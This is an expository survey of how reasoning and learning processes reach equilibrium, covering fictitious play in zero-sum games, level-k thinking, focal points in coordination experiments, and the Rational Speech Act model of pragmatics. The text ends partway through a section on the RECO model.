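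The players' actions would still not settle. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors. If both players begin with rock and break ties in the same way, each chooses rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 5 times, rock 7 times, paper 9 times, and so on. After 900 rounds, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 31%, 33% and 36%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But the next 61 choices are all rock, and an opponent who had noticed the pattern could win almost all of those rounds with paper.

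For players who reason in levels with equal weights, the same sequence means that everyone from level 900 to level 960 chooses rock with certainty. Their choices are not close to equilibrium, even though their beliefs are. This is less of a problem if a mixed strategy describes what others believe about a player, as Harsanyi proposed, because then the beliefs need to converge rather than the choices.

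Averages can hide a worse failure in the matching game. Suppose the first player starts as though she had already seen the other show 1 head and 1.4 tails, and the second as though he had seen 1.4 heads and 1 tail. She shows tails and he shows heads. Each then has a reason to switch, and they both keep switching every round, forever. Both averages approach 50% heads, which is a Nash equilibrium, yet the players never match, whereas they would match half the time if they tossed their coins.

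Outside zero-sum games, even the averages can cycle. Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964. Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets a payoff of 1 if the numbers match, and the second gets a payoff of 1 if her number is the next one up, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

In Shapley's game, if both players start with 1, the second player moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and so on. Play cycles through six combinations in a fixed order, and in the long run each stretch on one combination lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each stretch therefore makes up about 32% of all play so far when it ends, which keeps each number's share of play swinging between about 13% and 59%. In rock-paper-scissors the stretches also grow, but they become a vanishing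 fraction of past play, so each one disturbs the average less.

Mathematicians have proved convergence for several other classes of games. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists potential games, games in which all players have the same payoffs, and two-player games in which one player has only two actions, as long as the payoffs are not degenerate. Degenerate payoffs are excluded because in some games where each player has two actions, a badly chosen tie-breaking rule prevents convergence.

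### How slowly can averages converge?

Researchers measure progress by the *duality gap*, the total that the two players could gain by best responding to each other's averages. The gap is zero exactly when these averages form an equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors sequence, it is about 4/(3√t) after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. After 900 rounds, it is about 0.044.

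Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t in every zero-sum game. With ten actions per player, Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of t^(−1/18), at which halving the gap would take about 262,000 times as many rounds.

In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found games in which fictitious play converges almost as slowly as Robinson's bound allows, but only if the many ties are always broken in the most harmful way. In 2021 Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono showed that Karlin's rate holds in those games if the players follow a fixed rule for ties. This left open whether harmful tie-breaking was the only cause of slow convergence.

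Wang constructed a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the gap shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch, then moves to the next and eventually returns. Play in each copy undoes part of the progress made in the others, as though the players restarted rock-paper-scissors at the beginning of every stretch.

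In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to every rate of the form t^(−1/k). Their game for a given k has (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and again no ties after the first step. They build the game for k + 1 from the game for k by adding 2k + 3 actions. Play follows a long stretch of the smaller game's sequence, then passes through the added actions, which restore the relative scores so that another stretch can begin. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and proved it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

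| Game | Gap shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Wang, 10 actions | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 20 actions | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 76 actions | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

So no single power of t guarantees a minimum speed of convergence in all zero-sum games. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game ensure Karlin's rate, and whether convergence in a game with n actions can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows without harmful tie-breaking. In their family of games, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas in Robinson's bound it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

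The slowness comes from the step sizes. Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that if the average moves continuously, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t in every zero-sum game. While each player's best response stays the same, moving a share s of the way towards it reduces the gap by exactly that share. A step that carries the players past the point where a best response changes reduces the gap by less.

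Markakis and Santorinaios therefore choose the share at each step that makes the gap as small as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start at rock should move two thirds of the way to paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses. If both players then pick paper again, any further move widens the gap, so the best share is zero and they stop moving. Requiring a small minimum share prevents this, and the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. This is a good way to compute an equilibrium, but a less natural account of how two people think, because both must use the same share and choose it to reduce their combined gap.

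### Averages that approach a set but no point in it

Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If a player has many equilibrium strategies, the average may keep moving among them and never settle on one. In Moon's simplest example, player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts.

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action | Player 2: third action |
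|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Player 1: second action** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, player 2 always chooses the third action, and player 1 can choose the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's average is inside that range, player 2 chooses the third action, which gives player 1 the same payoff from either of his actions. Player 1 therefore keeps repeating his last choice until his average passes the edge of the range. Player 2 then chooses an action that rewards player 1 for switching. After he switches, his average drifts to the other edge, which takes about twice as long as all the play before it.

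Moon proves that no way of breaking ties can make player 1's average settle on a point if four conditions hold:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action.
- Player 1's set of equilibrium strategies has positive size, so with two actions it is an interval, and with three it has an area.
- Every strategy in that set gives every action a positive probability.
- Player 1's average starts outside the set, as it does if he begins with no history at all.

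Almost every game with randomly drawn payoffs has a single equilibrium, so the second condition fails. It can hold when the payoffs are round numbers, as they often are in textbooks and experiments. The wandering does not hurt the players in the long run, because the duality gap still shrinks to zero. But player 1's frequencies never stop moving, so a test that requires them to stop would never detect an equilibrium.

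## If there are several equilibria, does the starting belief decide?

In a zero-sum game such as Moon's, each player's own payoff is the same in every equilibrium. In many other games, payoffs differ between equilibria, so it matters which one the players reach.

The standard example is the *stag hunt*. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table shows one hunter's payoff.

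| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the best response only if p is above 0.75.

Suppose level-0 players hunt stag half the time. Hunting stag is then worth 2, less than hunting hare, so level-1 players hunt hare. Level-2 players expect this and hunt hare too, as do players at every higher level. If level-0 players instead hunt stag 80% of the time, hunting stag is worth 3.2, more than hunting hare, and players at every higher level hunt stag. In both cases the reasoning converges in one step, and the starting belief determines which equilibrium it reaches.

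An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting beliefs from which reasoning leads to it. Hare's basin runs from 0 to 0.75, and stag's from 0.75 to 1. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one with the larger basin. Its action is also the best response to a 50/50 belief. Here hare is risk dominant, although both hunters would be better off if they both hunted stag. If a hare were worth 1, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and stag would be risk dominant.

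Level-k players who start from a random level 0 therefore choose the risk-dominant action in such games, as Crawford and colleagues point out, although none of them is looking for an equilibrium. Noisy introspection also gives a unique prediction here, because it too starts from an even belief.

### A run on a bank

With more than two players, an average belief may not determine the choice. Crawford and colleagues discuss an example by the economist Lawrence Summers in which each investor has lent $10 to the same borrower. Investors who stay gain $1 if enough others stay, and lose their $10 if too many withdraw. Investors who withdraw neither gain nor lose. Staying is the best response only if an investor is at least 91% sure that enough others will stay. Level 1 is less sure than that, so it withdraws, and so does every higher level.

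Now suppose the possible loss is only 50 cents, which lowers the required probability to one third. There are 30 investors, and 20 must stay. If an investor imagines the others each tossing a coin, the chance that at least 19 of those 29 stay is 7%, so the investor withdraws. If the investor imagines that they will all stay or all withdraw, with equal probability, the chance is 50% and the investor stays, even though each of the others stays with probability one half in both cases. Crawford and colleagues note that the usual definition of risk dominance assumes independent choices, and that experiments raise doubts about whether people think of others' choices as independent.

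### Repeated play with occasional mistakes

Hunters who meet every day can start from what happened the day before. Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, ask whether their depth of reasoning then affects which equilibrium they end up playing. Their model makes these assumptions:

- In every period, each player has a fixed chance of revising, independently of the others.
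- Level 0 is the current play, so level 1 responds to what the others last did.
- Players usually choose a best response but sometimes make mistakes, and costlier mistakes are rarer.
- Players don't expect others to make mistakes.

In the short run, depth of reasoning matters a great deal. Suppose Alice hunts stag and Bob hunts hare. If both are at level 1, sooner or later one of them revises alone and they match. If both are at level 2, Alice expects Bob to switch to stag, so she stays with stag, while Bob expects Alice to switch to hare, so he stays with hare. Neither ever moves, so without mistakes they never match. This differs from the mismatch that simultaneous revision can cause, in which the players swap choices.

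Mistakes eventually lead both pairs to hunt hare, because a hunter who expects stag loses only 1 by hunting hare, while one who expects hare loses 3 by hunting stag. With logit responses and a precision of 3, a hunter who expects stag hunts hare in 4.7% of revisions, and one who expects hare hunts stag in 0.012%. In the long run, two level-2 hunters then both hunt hare 99.5% of the time, and two level-1 hunters who seldom revise at the same moment do so 99.7% of the time.

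Nax and Newton prove that as mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at a strictly risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100% at every depth of reasoning, even if players have different levels and those levels vary randomly over time. For larger games they use a stronger condition called *generalised risk dominance*. It covers every pair of situations in which each player chooses action A at least once. For each player, A's advantage in either situation must be at least as large as any disadvantage it has in the other. The theorem doesn't apply to games with no such action. It does apply to people in a network who each want to use the same technology as their contacts, if one technology is risk dominant between any two of these people.

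The result also depends on players making a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. If all mistakes were equally likely, the two level-2 hunters would each choose stag half the time.

The long run can also take a very long time to reach. At a precision of 10, a level-2 hunter who starts on stag revises about 22,000 times, on average, before hunting hare by mistake, so the starting point would still determine the outcome for any realistic number of hunts.

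### Matching without a payoff difference

Payoffs give no such guidance in the matching game, because matching on heads is neither better nor safer than matching on tails. If level 0 shows heads 51% of the time, every higher level shows heads, and if it shows heads 49% of the time, they all show tails. If the two players start from beliefs that favour different sides, private reasoning won't lead them to match. So an explanation of why people agree has to explain why their starting beliefs favour the same side.

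Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people look for a *focal point*, an option that stands out and that they expect to stand out to others. He showed eight people a map with houses, roads, a pond and a river, and asked where they would go to meet another parachutist who had the same map. Seven chose the only bridge.

Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, repeated this with 61 students, who earned a dollar if they matched. Of these, 59% chose the bridge and 25% chose a spot marked "x". When other participants chose from a written list of the same places, only 5% chose the bridge and 49% chose the x. The payoffs and options were the same, so the picture must have made the bridge focal.

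### Do people start from what stands out?

If people reason in levels, their choices in a matching game should follow from what they think others would pick without any reason to match. To test this, experimenters ask some participants to simply pick an option and then guess what someone else picked, and ask other participants to try to match each other.

In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) did this with sets of two American presidents and one Chinese city. They asked another group to identify the option that differed from the others. The table shows how often participants chose the city.

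| Options | Pick | Guess a pick | Match | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% |

With two obscure presidents, people who wanted to match chose the city more often than the guesses would suggest. Some of them probably used *team reasoning*, which means looking for a rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it, such as "choose the odd one out." With Lincoln and Washington in the set, the choices of people trying to match were closer to the guesses, and two players would have matched only about a third of the time, no better than chance. Yet nearly everyone could identify the city as different when asked. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options distract people from a rule that would have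 worked.

An earlier experiment by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, which Gneezy and Rottenstreich summarise, found both kinds of reasoning in different countries. Dutch participants saw Mannheim among four capital cities. 17% guessed that others had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match. English participants saw Calais among four capitals, and most chose Paris when guessing (51%) and when matching (61%). Levels that start from salience can explain the English choices but not the Dutch ones.

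### Small payoff differences

Agreement on a focal point can be fragile. In a 2008 study that Crawford and colleagues describe, Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked pairs to choose between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and a little-known building across the street. When matching on either building paid both players $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get a dollar more if they matched on the Sears Tower and the other would get a dollar more if they matched on the other building, only about 60% chose the Sears Tower.

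Those payoffs were hypothetical, but a paid version with the labels X and Y, where X was more salient, had a similar result. The last column shows how often two randomly paired players would match.

| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 if both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1 chooses X | Player 2 chooses X | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 5.10 and 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
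| 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Most players chose the label that was better for their partner when the difference was ten cents, and the one that was better for themselves when it was larger. Both patterns make players less likely to match than if both had tossed a coin.

A level-k model can produce this reversal. Suppose a level-0 player has a 52% chance of choosing the label that pays them more. Player 1, reasoning at level 1, then expects 0.52 × 5 = 2.60 from X. Y is worth 0.48 × 5.10 = 2.45 with the small difference, but 0.48 × 6 = 2.88 with the next larger one, so player 1 switches from X to Y. Level 2 does the opposite of level 1, so the model produces the reversal only if players at odd levels outnumber those at even levels.

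*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes made people coordinate more on the salient label when payoffs were symmetric, but not when they were asymmetric. So carelessness over small sums probably doesn't fully explain why people fail to coordinate when payoffs are asymmetric.

### Choosing level 0 after seeing the data

In this calculation, any value between about 50.5% and 54.5% would have worked, but 49% would not. Schipper and Zhou therefore want the researcher to choose the value before seeing the results.

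Researchers have mostly debated this using hide and seek, a game with only one equilibrium. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time. In experiments by Ariel Rubinstein and Amos Tversky, and in similar versions, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box or its equivalent, so seekers won 32% of the time.

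Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri fitted a level-k model to these choices in 2007. In this model, level-0 players favour the two end boxes most and the third box least.

1. Level-1 hiders choose the third box, where a level-0 seeker is least likely to look. Level-1 seekers look in an end box.
2. Level-2 seekers therefore look in the third box. Level-2 hiders avoid the ends and split evenly between B and the third box.
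3. Level-3 seekers split in the same way, while level-3 hiders avoid the third box.
4. Nobody at level 4 chooses the third box.

With the estimated shares of 19%, 32%, 24% and 25% for levels 1 to 4, about 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers should choose the third box, which is close to the data. But Crawford and Iriberri assumed that the ends were more salient than B because this fitted the data better, even though it went against their intuition.

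Wolff (2017), in *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*, measured the salience of the boxes in nine ways, including picks, guesses and ratings. B was the most salient box by every measure. When 405 people simply picked a box, 35% picked the third and only 6% the last, nearly the reverse of what the model needs. The fitted level 0 removes 97% of the equilibrium prediction's squared error, but the best one based on measured salience removes only 29%.

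Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested whether one level 0 works for several games with the same labels. Each set of labels had an odd one out. Players who wanted to match chose it more than 75% of the time, so in a level-k model it must be the label level 0 chooses most often. The other players were hiders, seekers, and pairs who both win if they choose differently. At each of levels 1 to 3, players in exactly one of these three roles should choose the odd label, and at level 4 players in all three should. The share choosing it, averaged over the three roles, must therefore be at least a third, whatever the mix of levels. It was 22% with four options and 16% with eight, too low even after allowing for errors. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also calculate that plausible versions of Crawford and Iriberri's model could have fitted 7 of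 the 18 patterns that hide-and-seek data might have shown, so the model's success was not very surprising.

Crawford (2018) argues in his reply, *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, that even a naive person can tell a matching game from hide and seek, so there is no reason to expect the same level 0 in both. He adds that fitting a model after the fact is often an efficient way to discover facts about behaviour. Both points are reasonable, but a model fitted this way still needs a test on new data. Crawford also accepts that team reasoning is the most promising model for pure matching games, which is a large concession because level 0 alone would decide the outcome in those games.

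### Measuring level 0 separately

An independent measurement of level 0 cannot use the choices it is meant to explain. Picks by other people meet this standard, but Crawford and colleagues doubt that they measure level 0, because someone may pick a label they like, and because a player knows that the opponent is playing a game and not just picking. Wolff's ratings partly answer the second objection, since B still came first when participants rated the boxes after hearing the rules of hide and seek.

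Another approach is to ask people how they reasoned. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, paid participants for written accounts of their thinking and used these to infer their level-0 beliefs. The beliefs were close to 50 on average, and almost 60% of the higher-level players started from exactly 50. This supports the usual assumption of 50 for number-guessing games, where no label stands out.

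For pictures, Li and Camerer used an algorithm that other researchers had trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look in the first few seconds, and added no free parameters. Its predictions correlated with how well people matched on locations in images (r = 0.57). In hide and seek on images, seekers won more often than they would in equilibrium, and a level-k model with the predicted salience as level 0 could explain this. But on Schelling's map, the algorithm did not pick out the x, which a quarter of the students chose, perhaps because they knew that an x marks buried treasure. In games shown as payoff tables, visual salience had only a small and statistically weak effect.

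## Do speakers and listeners who model each other reach agreement?

A speaker and a listener also play a matching game. The speaker has a meaning in mind and chooses a word, the listener hears the word and chooses a meaning, and both succeed if the two meanings are the same. Any code that gives each meaning its own word would work, even one in which "yes" means no, so the game has many equilibria. But for people who share a language, the natural starting belief is that words have their literal meanings.

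Suppose a guest says she ate some of the biscuits. This is literally true even if she ate them all, but most listeners would conclude that a few are left, because otherwise she could have said "all". In the table, 1 means the word is true of the situation and 0 means it is false.

| | She ate some but not all | She ate all |
|---|---|---|
| **"some"** | 1 | 1 |
| **"all"** | 0 | 1 |

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, describe such reasoning with the two equations given earlier, with the speaker as the teacher and the listener as the learner. Each multiplies the other's probabilities by a prior and normalises. If both priors are uniform, they only need to normalise. The listener divides each row of the table by its sum, the speaker divides each column of the result by its sum, and they repeat.

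1. The listener takes the words literally, so "some" has a 1/2 chance of meaning all.
2. A speaker who means all compares this 1/2 with the certainty of being understood if she says "all". She says "some" with probability 1/3.
3. A speaker who means some but not all always says "some". The listener compares 1 with 1/3 and gives all a probability of 1/4.
4. The speaker who means all now says "some" with probability 1/5, and the listener's next figure is 1/6.

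At the listener's k-th step, the chance that the listener misreads "some" as meaning "all" is 1/(2k). This chance tends to zero, so the two words end up with separate meanings, but it takes fifty steps to fall to 1%.

Mathematicians call this alternation *Sinkhorn scaling*. Brossard and Leuridan trace it to Kruithof, who used it in 1937 to estimate telephone traffic between exchanges (*Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*, 2016).

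### When ambiguity remains

Words can also fit a meaning to some degree. Suppose "green" fits a greenish shade twice as well as a bluish one, while "turquoise" fits both equally.

| | Greenish shade | Bluish shade |
|---|---|---|
| **"green"** | 2 | 1 |
| **"turquoise"** | 1 | 1 |

On hearing "green", the listener first gives the greenish shade a probability of 0.667, then 0.588, then 0.586, where it stays. On hearing "turquoise", the listener ends up giving the bluish shade the same probability. The reasoning settles almost at once, but it leaves a probability of about 0.41 on the other shade, and the listener identifies the right shade only 51% of the time. "Green" even becomes less informative than its literal meaning.

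Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*, explain where the iteration stops. The table's *cross ratio* is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries divided by the product of the other two, which is 2 here. Dividing a row or column by its sum changes both products by the same factor, so the ratio is still 2 at the end. The final rows and columns must all sum to 1, so the top-left and bottom-right entries both equal some number p and the other two equal 1 − p. Solving p²/(1 − p)² = 2 gives p ≈ 0.586. For "some" and "all", the zero in the table makes the cross ratio infinite, so the only possible result is that each word ends up with a single, separate meaning.

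A third dictionary has two synonyms and one very general word.

| | Sofa | Chair | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"sofa"** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **"couch"** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **"furniture"** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance that "furniture" means the sofa falls from 1/3 to 1/15 to 1/63. In the limit, the listener thinks "furniture" is equally likely to mean the chair or the desk, and a speaker who means the sofa says "sofa" half the time and "couch" half the time. One table can't hold both sets of probabilities, because the listener needs the row for "couch" to sum to 1, which makes the column for the sofa sum to 2. Scaling that column to sum to 1, as the speaker needs, makes the row for "couch" sum to 1/2. A computer that keeps normalising one table will therefore alternate between two versions forever. But the listener's version and the speaker's version each settle, so neither person keeps changing their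 mind.

### Pairing words with meanings

To tell which of these outcomes will occur, try to pair every word with a different meaning that it fits. For a table with as many words as meanings, and uniform priors, there are three possibilities:

- If every non-zero entry belongs to some complete pairing, the table settles quickly and these entries all stay above zero. "Green" and "turquoise" can pair with the shades either way round.
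- If a complete pairing exists but some non-zero entry belongs to none, the table settles slowly and that entry fades to zero. "Some" cannot pair with all, because "all" would then have no meaning left.
- If no complete pairing exists, the row and column normalisations approach two different tables. "Sofa" and "couch" both need the sofa.

The condition for fast convergence is called *total support*. When it holds, the final table has zeros exactly where the original had them, according to *On the convergence of doubly stochastic Markov chains* (2026). *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form* (Idel, 2016) covers more than 70 years of research on when row and column factors can make all the sums equal 1. The normalisations usually approach the final table without ever reaching it exactly. If a complete pairing exists and they do reach that table exactly, they do so within two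 steps, according to *Sinkhorn limits in finitely many steps* (2019).

Yang and colleagues sketch a short proof that a complete pairing is enough for convergence. The proof uses the product of the entries in one such pairing. After a column normalisation, the row sums average 1, so their product is at most 1. Dividing each row by its sum therefore raises the product of the paired entries or leaves it unchanged, and the same holds for columns. Since the product of the paired entries never decreases and can't exceed 1, it converges. For "some" and "all", it is 1/2, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, and so on.

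They also prove that understanding becomes perfect in the limit only if there is exactly one complete pairing of words with meanings. This can be true even when some words are general. "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" overlap heavily, but if the meanings are a Dalmatian, a poodle and a cat, only one pairing is possible. If every word fits every meaning slightly, there are many pairings, and no amount of this reasoning removes the ambiguity.

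### Unequal priors

The priors in these equations don't accumulate, but they affect the outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that Sinkhorn scaling still describes the reasoning if each word's row must add up to that word's prior and each meaning's column to that meaning's prior. Brossard and Leuridan give examples in which a two-by-two table with one zero shows all three kinds of behaviour, depending on these totals. Their totals give the following results for the biscuits.

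| Prior for the meaning all | Prior for the word "some" | Chance of misreading "some" | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 33%, 6.7%, 1.6% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50%, 25%, 17% | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 67%, 53%, 51% | 50% |

In the last row, guests usually finish the biscuits and speakers prefer the word "some". "Some" has two thirds of the total, but the meaning "some but not all" has only one third, so half the uses of "some" must mean "all". In the first row, the share of "some" is too small to cover the meaning "some but not all". No table has the required totals, and the row and column normalisations approach different tables. Yet the listener learns to read "some" correctly fastest in this case.

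### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the *Rational Speech Act* model (RSA) in 2012 to explain how people interpret words in context. It adds a cost for each word and a *sharpness*, α, which controls how strongly the speaker favours the word that the listener is most likely to read correctly. The speaker's probability of choosing a word is proportional to

(listener's probability of the intended meaning)^α × e^(−α × cost)

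This is a logit response with precision α, in which the payoff is the logarithm of the listener's probability, minus the cost. The listener still multiplies the speaker's probabilities by a prior and normalises. When α is 1, there are no costs and the priors are equal, the model reduces to Sinkhorn scaling.

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, use an example with three faces. One has only a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker says "glasses", which fits two faces. A speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", but no single word identifies the face with glasses and a moustache. With a sharpness of 1, the probability the listener gives that face rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 75% over three rounds.

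Sharpness can reverse the effect of further reasoning. The table shows the listener's probability that "green" means the greenish shade.

| Round | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.588 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.586 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.586 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.586 | 0.996 |

The speaker's step raises the cross ratio to the power α, and normalising does not change it. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio's logarithm by α, so α acts as a feedback slope. The difference between the words dies out if α is below 1 and grows until each word has one meaning if α is above 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that 1 is also the critical value in larger tables, where the best possible outcome for the model changes at α = 1 from uninformative words to a one-to-one code. Their proof assumes equal numbers of words and meanings,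 equal priors, no costs and no zeros.

Low sharpness does less damage when some word-meaning pairs have zero probability. For "some" and "all", a sharpness of 0.5 leaves the chance of misreading "some" at 25%. A sharpness of 2 reduces it from 50% to 17%, 2.6% and 0.07% in successive steps, so a sharper speaker also avoids the slow convergence of ordinary Sinkhorn scaling.

### One objective for both

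Many researchers had assumed that each round of RSA improves communication, or at least the speaker's expected payoff. Zaslavsky and colleagues show that it improves something else:

randomness of the speaker's choices + α × expected payoff

They measure randomness by *entropy*, which is zero if the speaker always uses the same word for a given meaning and highest if she uses all words equally often. The RSA speaker is the only speaker who maximises this sum for a fixed listener, and the RSA listener also maximises it for a fixed speaker.

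Therefore, as long as each player responds to the other's latest position, every step that changes anything raises the sum, so the steps cannot cycle. The potential in a potential game rules out cycles in the same way.

But the sum can rise while communication gets worse. Suppose each of two words fits its own meaning nine times as well as the other, and the sharpness is 0.5.

| Round | Speaker uses the better word | Shared objective | Listener understands |
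|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.235 | 70% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.312 | 57% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.337 | 52% |

The objective approaches 0.347, at which point the speaker chooses words by coin toss and the listener learns nothing. The listener's steps never lower the expected payoff, because the listener has no influence on the speaker's randomness. The speaker's steps can lower it, because she gives up some clarity for randomness. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret randomness as a way to save effort, since choosing words precisely takes work. Even when sharpness is high enough to make clarity worth the effort, the process may stop at a local maximum that is not the best code available.

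In earlier simulations, Yuan and colleagues found that listeners understood more with every added round, although most of the gain came in the first few. They filled square tables of 10 to 50 words at random with ones and zeros and set the sharpness to 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that such simulations did not show the decline because the speakers were already choosing almost as randomly as the dictionary allowed, so their choices could not become much more random.

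Yuan and colleagues also found that speakers and listeners did better if both considered only a few of the most likely options. Considering two options worked better than considering one. With only one, each side quickly settled on a one-to-one code, but the two codes often differed.

*Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends the shared objective to conversations in which both sides have private information, such as a patient's symptoms and a doctor's expertise. It defines a separate objective for each turn, so the guarantee against cycling covers the reasoning within a turn but not the conversation as a whole.

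### Slightly different dictionaries

So far, both sides have started from the same table, but real speakers and listeners never have identical dictionaries. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that, as long as the scaling converges, small enough differences between the starting tables lead to small differences in the result. An example in the *Supplementary Text of A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* illustrates that how small they must be depends on the sharpness. The speaker's table has rows (1, 5, 0), (0, 1, 6) and (0, 0, 1), with only one complete pairing, so she ends up with a perfect code. The listener's table is the same except for 0.1 in place of the zero at the bottom left.

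That entry creates a second complete pairing, with a product of 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, against 1 for the original. The listener now prefers the wrong code and understands only 41% of the time. If both sides first raise their tables to the power 3, understanding falls to 25%, and it tends to zero as the power grows. High sharpness helps people who share a dictionary to separate meanings, but it can make a small disagreement between dictionaries prevent almost all understanding.

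### How many steps do people take?

Psychologists study this with *reference games*, in which a participant sees several objects and a one-word message and must choose the object the speaker meant. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared RSA's predictions with the choices that Adam Vogel and colleagues recorded in a game like the one with the three faces. The fit improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse. The best version used a sharpness of 0.9 and one round, and its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.98.

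Zaslavsky and colleagues also tested a variant, RD-RSA, that penalises the amount of information words carry instead of rewarding randomness. Its speaker favours words she uses often overall. If a vague word such as "friend" fits every face and the sharpness is low, this speaker says "friend" every time, whereas the RSA speaker uses all the words almost equally. The variant fitted people's choices about as well, with a correlation of 0.97, but it did so with a sharpness of 1.2 and five rounds. One therefore can't infer from the data how many steps people took without already knowing which model is right.

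*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) used games that require different numbers of steps. Participants saw monsters and robots with hats or scarves, and there was no message for "robot". In a simple game, the message "red hat" fits both a green monster and a robot. A speaker who meant the monster could have said "green monster", so the listener should choose the robot. The listener can work this out by imagining a speaker who picks a true message at random, because that speaker would say "red hat" every time for the robot but only half the time for the monster. In a complex game, as with "glasses" above, the random speaker would use the message equally often for both objects, so the listener has to imagine a speaker who is trying to be informative, which takes another step.

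*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* summarises data in which 51 participants picked the right object in 77% of simple games and 57% of complex ones. Most individuals were consistent within a given kind of game, either choosing at chance or picking the right object at least 75% of the time. Franke and Degen found that a mixture of reasoning levels predicted the data better than a single level for everyone, especially for listeners. A model with one round of reasoning for the whole population may therefore describe an average of people who reason to different depths.

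Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, link these differences to logical reasoning ability and to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. But correct answers are imperfect evidence of either ability. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* warns that participants may reach them without the reasoning described in the models, and recommends asking participants how they chose.

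### Searching for an equilibrium instead

Because RSA's predictions depend on where the reasoning starts and stops, *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas) proposes a model, RECO, that defines the outcome by what people want from communication. Each player gains 1 point if the listener finds the right meaning. The speaker loses points for words that take more effort, and both players lose points, scaled by a weight λ, for departing from the words' default meanings. A small λ allows almost any efficient code, while a large λ keeps the players close to the default meanings.

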